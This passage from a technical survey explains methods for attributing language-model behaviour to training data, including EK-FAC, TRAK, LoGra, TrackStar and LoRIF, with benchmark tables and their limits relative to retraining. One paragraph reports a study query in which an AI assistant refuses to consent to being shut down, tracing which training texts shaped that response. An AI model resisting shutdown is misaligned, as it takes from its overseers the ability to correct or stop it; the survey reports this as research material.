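5. Take the dot product with the gradient of every candidate training example.

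The results of the first three steps are reused for all later queries. In the example with one weight, the third step measures the correct curvature, 2. In a real layer, EK-FAC corrects the amount of curvature along each of its directions but not the directions, which may differ from the true ones.

Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's for large models. But their proof assumes that the EK-FAC matrix has the same eigenvectors as the true one, so it leaves out the errors from wrong eigenvectors and from treating layers separately. Extra computation cannot remove those errors, whereas LiSSA gets closer to the exact answer the longer it runs.

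| Method | Main assumption | Work per model | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Positive curvature, consistent products | None | One pass through the data per step |
| LiSSA | Enough updates, well-chosen step size | Tuning | Often thousands of products on batches |
| Arnoldi | Only the steepest directions matter | About one product per stored vector | A projection and a division |
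| K-FAC | Separate layers, activations independent of errors | One pass through a sample | Small matrix multiplications |
| EK-FAC | Separate layers, K-FAC's directions | Two passes through a sample | Small matrix multiplications |

All five leave the candidates' gradients still to be computed.

### From 300 million parameters to billions

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to make influence functions practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster at computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product. To compute fewer training gradients, they scored dozens of queries in the same pass through the data and tried first filtering the training sequences by word overlap with the query.

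One query was a response in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer faces separation from its crew. Even so, influence fell to nearly zero when a training text had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

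These rankings are estimates, and Grosse and colleagues did not check them by retraining. They instead measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the parameters would change if they had to stay close to their current values. They also analyzed only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, not the attention layers, and searched only a fraction of the pre-training data. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a newer method called LoRIF, which stores gradients in compressed form, works on larger models, with 70 billion parameters.

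Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to compare how two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and simple mathematical ones. Scoring the full pre-training set was infeasible, so they sampled five million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, and scored them for 80 queries per model at once. They estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents, which required fitting more than 300 billion numbers, but computing the gradients of the sampled documents took longer.

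For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 highest-ranked documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. A document's influence on one question about the slope of a line predicted its influence on other slope questions. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, often ranked near the top. Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learn procedures from such documents instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens may have missed rarer, more influential documents.

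Ruis and colleagues also tested their scores by retraining, though on much smaller problems. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and ranked the training examples by their influence on 50 validation examples. Then they removed the top of the ranking and fine-tuned the original model again, five times for each setting. The table gives the resulting perplexity on the validation examples, a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss:

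| Examples removed | At random | By TracIn | By influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| 150 | 22.10 | 22.25 | 22.73 |
| 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |

Removing the 300 examples ranked highest by influence functions raised perplexity by 0.90 more than removing 300 at random. This extra increase was three times that from removing the examples ranked highest by TracIn, and much larger than the differences between repeated runs. Ruis and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, and report that accuracy fell further when they chose which examples to remove by influence than when they chose by gradient similarity or at random.

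The comparison is good evidence that using curvature works better than a single gradient dot product. But it used TracIn with only the final checkpoint, so it doesn't show that influence functions beat TracIn with well-chosen checkpoints. It also covered only fine-tuning, so the pre-training rankings remain unverified.

The method is also most computationally practical for fine-tuning. For the developer with the wrong cutoff date, fitting EK-FAC to 100,000 of the 1.7 million post-training documents adds perhaps a tenth to the computation needed for all the documents' gradients, and dozens of other queries could share the same pass.

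### Does better curvature improve attribution?

Influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate, so a more accurate inverse Hessian might not improve their predictions of how retraining changes a model. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 models per setting to compute the LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix gave the highest scores. Treating the layers as separate lowered the score, EK-FAC lowered it further, and K-FAC scored lowest.

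They also measured how much each approximation contributed to the total loss of accuracy between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, the shares were as follows:

| Approximation | Curvature error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix for the Hessian | 4% | 72% | under 1% | 5% |
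| Separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Early in training, the Gauss-Newton approximation caused only 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs it had little effect, and treating the layers separately lowered LDS the most. An approximation's matrix error is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms attribution. The percentages also don't show the size of the total drop, which shrank as training converged and the methods' scores moved closer together. The networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues used no damping but instead discarded directions with curvatures below 10⁻⁴, so the order of the methods may generalize better than the percentages.

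Wang and colleagues found similar benefits on larger models with a method called ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it with updates like LiSSA's. ASTRA also uses EK-FAC to rescale each update so that steep and flat directions converge at similar speeds. If an approximation estimates the curvatures in the four-point example as 6 and 3 instead of 8 and 2, using it alone gives the first and third points the same score, 0.33. One rescaled update with a step size of 1 changes the scores to 0.22 and 0.44, and a second changes them to 0.26 and 0.48, close to the exact 0.25 and 0.5.

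On two regression datasets, three image datasets and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, often around 0.5 for a single model and 0.6 when scores were averaged over several models. The largest gain was for a convolutional image classifier, where ASTRA's averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 updates. It has to repeat these updates for every query, but if the search covers millions of documents, the documents' gradients still take most of the computation.

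Wang and colleagues also measured which directions the scores depend on. On two image datasets, they restricted the influence calculation to directions with curvatures above 0.1, then above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. Including the flatter directions raised the LDS substantially, and it kept rising as the solver converged in them. LiSSA converges last in these directions, methods that keep only the directions of highest curvature discard them, and heavy damping suppresses them. A large λ is therefore risky, even though it makes the equation easier to solve.

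The evidence from pre-training is less clear. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same data without the sentences that contain the pattern. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, which ties the behaviour to the removed sentences as a group. They measured how many of each method's top ten sentences came from that group.

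K-FAC did best on all four patterns, and plain gradient similarity did worst. The best results ranged from 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, TrackStar, which estimates curvature directly from compressed gradients, was slightly ahead of K-FAC, but no method exceeded 35%.

EK-FAC's correction made almost no difference here. Its rankings correlated with K-FAC's at 0.97 or higher, and average precision was 56.1% compared with 55.9%. In Hong and colleagues' tests on the network above, the same correction accounted for 18% to 39% of the loss in LDS, but the two studies measure different things. Precision in the top ten depends only on whether each sentence contains the pattern, so "the boy hurt his knee" counts as a mistake for a query about "himself", even if that sentence helped the model. The order below tenth place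 has no effect on the score. A developer who wants a short list to read could probably skip the correction, but it may matter more for predicting the effect of removing data, which is closer to what Hong and colleagues tested.

How Sindlinger and colleagues handled the gradients mattered more than whether they used K-FAC or EK-FAC. In most of their experiments, they compressed every gradient by random projection, so that one stored copy could serve all queries. In a check with 16 queries per pattern, they compared this with keeping the training gradients at full size and compressing the query gradients instead, as Grosse and colleagues had done. The two approaches' rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75, even though both used nearly the same curvature.

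## Compressing gradients to search large datasets

For a model with seven billion parameters, the gradient of one training example takes up 14 gigabytes, so the gradients of a million examples take up 14 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 two-byte numbers reduces the total to about 8 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single graphics processor.

EK-FAC recomputes the training data's gradients for every new batch of queries. One pass over a language model's pre-training data often costs more than $1 million, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Developers can avoid repeating this pass by storing compressed gradients and reading them back for each query.

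### Random projection

Random projection shortens a gradient to *k* numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix with *k* rows. Each row gives one estimate of the dot product between two gradients. For example, the gradients (2, 0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0, −1) have a dot product of 3. The row of random signs (1, 1, 1, −1) has dot products of 4 and 3 with the two gradients, so its estimate is 4 × 3 = 12. The row (1, −1, 1, 1) gives 2 × (−1) = −2. A projection with both rows averages these estimates to get 5. The average over all 16 possible rows of signs is exactly 3, so the estimate tends to improve with more rows.

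If the matrix entries follow a normal distribution, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of

|*gᵢ*| |*g_q*| √((1 + *c*²)/*k*),

where |*g*| is a gradient's length and *c* is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. For unrelated gradients of length 1, this is about 0.016 at *k* = 4,096. The error barely depends on the dot product itself, so projection preserves large dot products well and drowns small ones in noise. Suppose one document has a true cosine similarity of 0.05 with the query, and a million others have a similarity of zero. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, about 700 of the unrelated documents will appear to have a similarity above 0.05. With 65,536 numbers, the standard deviation falls to 0.004 and practically none will.

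The longer projection takes up 131 gigabytes per million examples instead of 8, and answering a query requires reading all of it. The curvature matrix for the projected gradients has *k*² entries, so it grows from 17 million to 4.3 billion, and inverting it takes about 4,096 times as much work.

Preserving dot products also doesn't guarantee accurate influence scores. With a projection matrix P, the influence estimate becomes

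(P*g_q*)ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P*gᵢ*).

In the four-point regression used earlier to explain influence functions, projecting with the single row (1, 1) reduces each gradient to one number and the curvature matrix to 8 + 2 = 10. The first and third points then score 0.4 and 0.2, compared with 0.25 and 0.5 without projection. The single number combines the steep and flat directions, so dividing by the curvature no longer favours the third point. A projection with more rows keeps more of the directions separate.

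### TRAK

*TRAK* combines random projection with a way of treating a trained network as a logistic regression. This is a simple linear classifier for which statisticians have long had a good formula for leave-one-out effects. The method has five steps:

1. Use the log-odds of the correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as the query, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. Approximate the log-odds as a linear function of the parameters around their final values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the log-odds.
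2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a short vector φ.
3. Add up the outer products of the training examples' vectors to get a *k* by *k* matrix M. The score of example *i* is φ*_q*ᵀ M⁻¹ φ*ᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to that example's own label.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the scores smaller than that amount to zero.

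The factor 1 − *pᵢ* gives little weight to examples the model already fits. An example with *pᵢ* = 0.99 counts a fiftieth as much as one with *pᵢ* = 0.5. The full formula for logistic regression also divides by a term based on the example's leverage, but this made little difference in *TRAK*'s tests, so the method leaves it out.

Averaging over models reduces the noise from the random seed. Training them on different subsets also helps with duplicates, because some models will be trained on only one of the copies. The last step applies a cut-off, which assumes that each output depends on only a few training examples. *TRAK* picks the cut-off that gives the highest LDS on retrained models, so choosing it requires retraining.

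TRAK was a large improvement in 2023. On CIFAR-10, it reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 separately trained models, and 0.329 with 20 checkpoints from each of five training runs. In timings on one A100 graphics processor, it matched the accuracy of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Training the models for less time lowers the score considerably. With a shorter projection and 100 models, the LDS was 0.308 after 25 epochs, 0.265 after 10 and 0.100 after one.

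The paper also tested TRAK on a language model with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on abstracts that state facts. Removing the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuning again lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%. Removing the abstracts that actually state the facts lowered it by 12%, and removing the closest matches by word overlap, by 10%. The test covered just 50 queries.

### Which of TRAK's errors matter

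Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse three sources of error separately: the linear approximation, the random projection and the leave-one-out formula. They assume that there are more training examples than parameters, that training reaches a unique minimum, and that the curvature is of similar size in every direction. Most deep learning does not meet all of these assumptions. They show that their conditions on the model hold for ordinary linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. They give only a preliminary analysis of models with more parameters than training examples, such as a language model with thousands of parameters for each of the 1.7 million documents it was fine-tuned on.

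They compare a query that copies a training example, where removing that example should have a large effect, with a query unrelated to the training data. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *B* the length of the vector of true parameters, which they expect to be large in a big model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the true effect is about *B*²/*n* for the copy and at most about *B*/*n* for the unrelated query, so the copy's effect is larger by a factor of at least about *B*.

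In both cases, the linear approximation can cause an error as large as the effect itself, so the size of any one score is unreliable. But an unrelated example's error is also only about *B*/*n*, too small to raise its score to the level of the copy's, so TRAK can still identify the most influential examples when its scores are badly wrong. The leave-one-out formula adds an error smaller by a factor of √*n*, or 1,000 for a million examples, so it hardly matters.

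Projection is riskier because it shrinks the two scores by different amounts. Projecting from *d* parameters to *k* numbers shrinks the copy's score to *k*/*d* of its original size, but the unrelated example's score only to √(*k*/*d*). The copy's score falls faster with fewer terms because the dot product of a vector with itself is a sum of positive terms, while the terms for unrelated vectors have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If *B* is 100, projecting to 1% of the original length cuts the gap from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, and projecting to 0.01% eliminates it.

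Tong and colleagues simulated a three-class model with 200 parameters and measured the gap at each stage. The table shows the ratio of the 5th percentile score among the copies to the 95th percentile score among the unrelated examples. The two groups overlap when this ratio is below 1.

| Stage | Weak copy | Strong unrelated example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
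| Linear approximation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 numbers | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 numbers | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 numbers | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 numbers | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

The linear approximation made both scores 60% to 80% too large, so their ratio changed little. Projection to a quarter of the original length was enough to make the groups overlap.

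Practical systems compress far more than this. Compressing seven billion numbers to 4,096 leaves fewer than one for every million, and by this theory *B* would have to be well above 1,300 for the gap to remain. Real networks can probably tolerate more compression than the theory predicts, because their gradients tend to vary mainly along a few directions, whereas the theory treats all directions as about equally important. In the theory, averaging the scores from *M* independent models and projections also separates the two groups about as well as using one projection *M* times as long.

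The theory supports using TRAK to shortlist documents to read, but not paying contributors in proportion to their scores or relying on the order of examples with similar influence.

### Projecting each layer from two sides

A random matrix that shortens a gradient from eight billion numbers to 4,096 would take up about 128 terabytes, and multiplying the gradient by it would take longer than computing the gradient. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced, needs only about 1 gigabyte for its projection matrices. In each layer, it uses one small matrix to shorten a token's activation *a* and another to shorten its backpropagated error δ, then multiplies the two shortened vectors together.

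In the earlier example with *a* = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 1), the full gradient has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Projecting *a* with the row (1, 1) gives 3, projecting δ with (1, −1) gives 2, and their product is 6. Applying the same two rows to the full gradient also gives 6, so LoGra doesn't need to compute the full gradient. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, shortening *a* and δ to 64 numbers each gives a projected gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together have about 524,000 entries, compared with 69 billion for an unstructured projection.

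LoGra's structure can make the noise worse. Suppose two tokens have activations with a cosine similarity of 0.9 but unrelated errors, so the true similarity of their gradients is zero. An estimate from an unstructured projection to 4,096 numbers would have a standard deviation of 0.016. LoGra multiplies the activation similarity of about 0.9 by an error similarity estimated from only 64 numbers, so its standard deviation is about 0.11. Adding up many tokens and layers should reduce this noise, but LoGra may still need a longer projection to match the accuracy of an unstructured one.

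LoGra can also choose its matrices by K-FAC instead of at random, keeping the directions with the most curvature. Choe and colleagues justify this by noting that damping already reduces the contribution of flat directions. However, damping reduces it gradually, while the K-FAC option removes those directions entirely. In the ASTRA experiments, including flatter directions raised the LDS substantially, so this option may discard useful information.

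LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory in a test on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model and a dataset of one billion tokens. Most of the speed-up probably comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them. Choe and colleagues used retraining to check accuracy only for small models. For Llama 3, they judged the results by how closely the top-ranked texts resembled the model's output, which does not show that those texts caused the output.

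### TrackStar and pre-training data

TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues compared with BM25, uses the same two-sided projection and adds corrections for searching pre-training data:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example, leaving out the layer that converts tokens to vectors.
2. Divide each entry by √*v*, as Adam does.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix estimated from the projected gradients.
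5. Scale the vector to length 1, which makes the score a cosine similarity and keeps examples with large gradients from dominating every search.

The score is the dot product of the two vectors. Because both have been multiplied by R^(−1/2), the score includes the full correction R⁻¹, as in an influence function. The second step has to come before projection because otherwise a few parameters with unusually large gradients would affect all 65,536 numbers and could no longer be corrected individually.

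The curvature matrix is also unusual because it includes the queries:

R = *m* R_queries + (1 − *m*) R_training.

Chang and colleagues used *m* = 0.9 when they searched Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for web text. Their queries follow templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". When the matrix was based only on training data, texts that resembled the template ranked highly for many facts. Including the queries in the matrix reduces the weight of whatever they have in common. It also makes an example's score for one query depend on the other queries in the set, which is acceptable in a search but awkward for a fixed record of how much each document contributed.

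At two bytes per number, the full gradients of the eight-billion-parameter model for the web corpus's 365 million passages would take 5.8 exabytes to store, while the projected gradients would take 48 terabytes. Computing all the gradients took about half as much computation as training the model, because training had gone through the corpus twice. Retraining a model of this size was infeasible, so Chang and colleagues measured influence with the tail-patch score, which uses extra training instead.

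### LoRIF

Once the gradients are on disk, reading them takes most of the search time. In a test with GPT-2 small and 1,000 queries, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that loading gradients took 96% of LoGra's 211 seconds. Their method, LoRIF, reduces loading time by compressing the projected gradients a second time.

LoGra's projected gradient for one layer is a matrix. LoRIF approximates it as the outer product of two vectors, or as a sum of *c* such products, and stores only the vectors. A 256 by 256 matrix has 65,536 entries, while two vectors of length 256 have 512 in total. One pair of vectors would be exact for a single token, whose gradient is an outer product, but a text's gradient is a sum over many tokens. With one pair per layer, LoRIF captured only 30% to 39% of the gradients' squared size for GPT-2 small and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and 55% to 74% for Apertus, a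 model with 70 billion parameters. However, the storage saved allows a longer projection, which improved accuracy more than storing additional vectors did for the same total storage.

A longer projection requires a larger curvature matrix. If LoRIF shortened *a* and δ by only a factor of four, the matrix for one GPT-2 layer would take more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF instead finds the *r* steepest directions and divides by the curvature plus the damping in each. The Arnoldi method discards all other directions, but LoRIF treats their curvature as zero and divides by the damping alone. In the four-point example with damping of 1, using the curvature of only the steeper direction gives the first point its correct damped score of 0.22. The third point gets 1.0 instead of 0.33, but the ranking is still correct.

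Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small with 233,000 training texts, using one H200 GPU. To compute the LDS, they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. Storage is in GiB (1 GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes), and the last column gives the time for 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Stored gradients | Preparation | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | None | 7 hours | 20 hours |
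| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 6 hours | 287 s |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 37 minutes | 211 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 19 minutes | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 48 minutes | 26 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 18 minutes | 3 s |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 minutes | 16 s |

At the small and medium sizes, LoRIF is about as accurate as LoGra and uses a ninth of the storage. At the large size, it is more accurate than LoGra but takes much longer to prepare and somewhat longer to answer queries. EK-FAC, which doesn't compress the training gradients, is still the most accurate. LoRIF reached 0.388 without its second compression, so the long projection alone loses little of EK-FAC's accuracy, but this version needed 2,298 GiB of storage.

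Accounting for curvature made a larger difference than any of these choices. Plain dot products of projected gradients had an LDS of 0.058 with the same storage as the large version of LoGra. TrackStar reached 0.262 with that storage, below LoGra, perhaps because scaling every gradient to length 1 removes information about the size of its effect.

Li and colleagues searched fine-tuning examples for the two larger models. For OLMo 3, they searched 2.2 million examples, cut to 1,024 tokens, on one H200. For Apertus, they searched 3.8 million examples, cut to 512 tokens, on two H200s. The query times are for 1,000 queries.

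| Model | Method | Tail-patch score | Stored gradients | Preparation | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 68 hours | 782 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, small | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 68 hours | 36 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, large | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 72 hours | 470 s |
| Apertus 70B | LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 180 hours | 1,088 s |
| Apertus 70B | LoRIF, small | 0.26% | 334 GiB | 186 hours | 222 s |
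| Apertus 70B | LoRIF, large | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 200 hours | 844 s |

LoRIF's main reported saving, 20 times less storage than LoGra, comes from the first two rows, where LoRIF scored slightly lower. The preparation times hardly differ because nearly all of that time is spent computing gradients. Scores can't be compared between the two models because Li and colleagues chose the learning rate by hand for each and trained on the top 8 examples together for OLMo 3 and the top 48 together for Apertus.

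They did not retrain either large model to check the scores. To support the tail-patch score as a substitute, they showed that it rose roughly in line with the LDS across gradient methods on GPT-2 small. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a much smaller model. They also measured leave-one-out effects for 50 of 1,024 training examples on GPT-2 small, averaging over 50 seeds. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

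Going by these times, the developer with the wrong cutoff date would need very roughly 150 to 250 hours of H200 time to compute gradients for 1.7 million post-training documents on a 32-billion-parameter model. That assumes the developer cuts the documents to 1,024 tokens and that the time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of data. With just one question to answer, the developer doesn't need to store anything and can score each document during the pass with EK-FAC, which is also more accurate. Compressed gradients save time only if more questions follow.

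### Queries without gradients

All these methods compute a gradient for each query. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* moves that work to the preparation stage. For each training example, the method starts from the trained model and runs several steps of damped gradient descent with the example's weight slightly raised, then does the same with the weight slightly lowered. It saves the resulting parameter changes. For each query, it runs both altered models and divides the difference between their outputs by the difference in weight.

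In the four-point example, suppose the third point's weight changes to 1.01 and then to 0.99. With no damping and enough steps, the query's loss becomes 0.495 and 0.505. Dividing the difference in loss, −0.01, by the difference in weight, 0.02, gives −0.5, so raising the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5. This agrees with the influence estimate for removing the point. The gradient steps replace inverting the Hessian. In effect, the method runs LiSSA once for every training example in advance, instead of once for every query.

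Preparation takes far more compute than calculating one gradient per example. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose quickly up to about 200 steps. Preparing 1.7 million documents with 200 steps in each direction would take 680 million gradient steps. A faster version takes steps only with the raised weight and reverses the resulting change to approximate the effect of lowering it. This halves the work but makes the estimate less accurate.

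Each query also needs two forward passes per candidate training example, or 3.4 million passes for 1.7 million documents. A method that stores gradients needs only one backward pass for the query, followed by a search. The saved parameter changes have as many entries as full gradients, so without further compression each would again take up 14 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model.

The method is more practical for a small number of data sources. If a company wanted to divide royalties among 100 publishers, it could reweight each publisher's documents as a group and store the 100 resulting parameter changes, which would take up 1.4 terabytes. Each answer would need 200 additional forward passes, which is still a lot for a service that handles millions of queries.

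The evidence so far comes from a network with 110,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. The method had an LDS of about 0.49, which matched or exceeded the other methods in the benchmark, but its correlation with leave-one-out effects was only about 0.02. The paper calculates the method's computational savings from formulas and does not time it on a large model.

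## Where influence functions diverge from retraining

When Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning, their estimates matched retraining on a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks and concluded that the estimates mostly do not match retraining there.

The experiment used two test images, one with the highest loss in the test set and one with a median loss. For each, the 40 training images with the highest influence scores were removed in turn. After each removal, the finished model was trained for another 6% of the original steps, and the changes in loss were then correlated with the influence estimates. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

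| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With 40 training images, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The overall decline on MNIST is much larger than this, but many differences between neighbouring rows are not. Weight decay had no consistent effect. For the highest-loss image, training without it cut the small network's correlation on MNIST from 0.87 to 0.35, but raised ResNet18's on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

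Basu and colleagues also used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, with networks small enough that they could invert the Hessian exactly. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell with depth. Replacing the exact inverse with an iterative estimate made little difference, so a better solver would not have fixed the low correlations in wide and deep networks.

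Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They also criticised the test, giving an example in which the Spearman correlation was about 0.85 both for a network whose estimates tracked the true changes and for one whose estimates clearly did not. When they continued training the finished model, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where the influence estimate applies.

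However, Epifano and colleagues' own larger networks also did badly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation. Their reply therefore casts doubt on whether network size causes the poor match with retraining, but the poor match remains. They argue, fairly, that a flawed test is no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, but such a test doesn't show that they are accurate either.

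### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, locate the mismatch more precisely. They start with full retraining and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence estimate:

1. Retrain from the finished parameters instead of the original starting point. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap.
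2. Add damping, which penalises movement away from the finished parameters (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the training labels with the finished model's own predictions, so that the model counts as fully trained (the non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the objective with a quadratic approximation (linearization error).
5. Solve the resulting equation approximately (solver error).

In logistic regression, all five changes had small effects on the model's outputs. In neural networks, the first three had the largest effects, and the effects of the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. More computation on the inverse Hessian reduces only the fifth effect.

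### Several minima

Suppose a linear model has two parameters, starts at (0, 0) and trains on two examples, both with target 2. Example A has the input (1, 1) and example B has the input (1, 0). Only the parameters (2, 0) fit both examples. Without B, any parameters that add up to 2 fit. Retraining on A alone from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), so the prediction for B's input falls from 2 to 1. But if training on A alone starts from (2, 0), the parameters don't change because they already fit A, and the prediction stays at 2.

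The influence estimate for B is also zero, because the finished model fits B perfectly, which makes B's gradient zero. This is correct for retraining from the finished model but wrong for retraining from scratch. Computing the inverse Hessian exactly doesn't change the estimate. Finding B's effect requires information about the training path that the final parameters don't contain.

Basu and colleagues defended retraining from the finished model as a substitute for retraining from scratch, because the two gave similar parameters and similar correlations in their checks. But Bae and colleagues found that the difference between the two, called the warm-start gap, was one of the main sources of mismatch between influence functions and retraining. The substitution is therefore risky unless it has been checked on the network being studied.

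### Training that stops early

The influence formula assumes that the total gradient is zero, but developers usually stop training before that point. Further training then changes the model even if they remove no data. Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs on all the data, and the loss on one of two test images fell by 0.679. Removing a single image from the training set of 1.2 million would probably have changed that loss far less.

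The four-point regression used earlier shows how to separate the effect of removing a point from the effect of further training. Suppose training stops at (1, 0.8) instead of reaching the minimum at (1, 1). The query's loss is 0.72. Training to convergence without the third point raises the loss to 2.0, a change of 1.28. Training to convergence on all four points lowers it to 0.5, a change of −0.22. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the effect of removal, 1.28 − (−0.22) = 1.5, which is the leave-one-out effect for the converged model.

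Training for longer shrinks the non-convergence gap, but it also produces a different model, which may be overfitted. This gap was the largest of the five gaps in a small language model that Bae and colleagues stopped training after ten epochs to avoid overfitting. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives an influence formula that doesn't require a zero gradient. The formula requires an estimate of how the parameters would move if training continued, but the paper's main experiments omit this term.

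### Flat directions and damping

If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the data do not determine the parameters' position along it. As Grosse and colleagues note, the influence function then has no unique answer to approximate. Negative curvature means the model is not at a minimum, so further training could move it away even if no data were removed. Zhu and Cangelosi list early stopping among the causes of both problems.

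The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping make the equation solvable but change its solution. With damping λ, the parameters move only *h*/(*h* + λ) of the undamped distance along a direction with curvature *h*. At λ = 0.001, the value Bae and colleagues used, this fraction is 99% for a curvature of 0.1, 50% for 0.001 and 1% for 0.00001. In their tests, more damping lowered the solver and linearization errors but widened the proximity gap.

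More computation helps to some extent, because a developer who runs more solver steps can use less damping, but it can't help in directions that the data leave undetermined.

### Training in stages

A chat model first trains on web text and then on one or more smaller datasets. The final parameters don't necessarily minimise the loss on any of these datasets, or on all of them together. The influence formula uses only gradients and curvature at the final parameters, so it doesn't account for the order of training. If two training runs used the same datasets in opposite orders and ended at the same parameters, each document would get the same score in both, even if later training had erased its effect in one of them.

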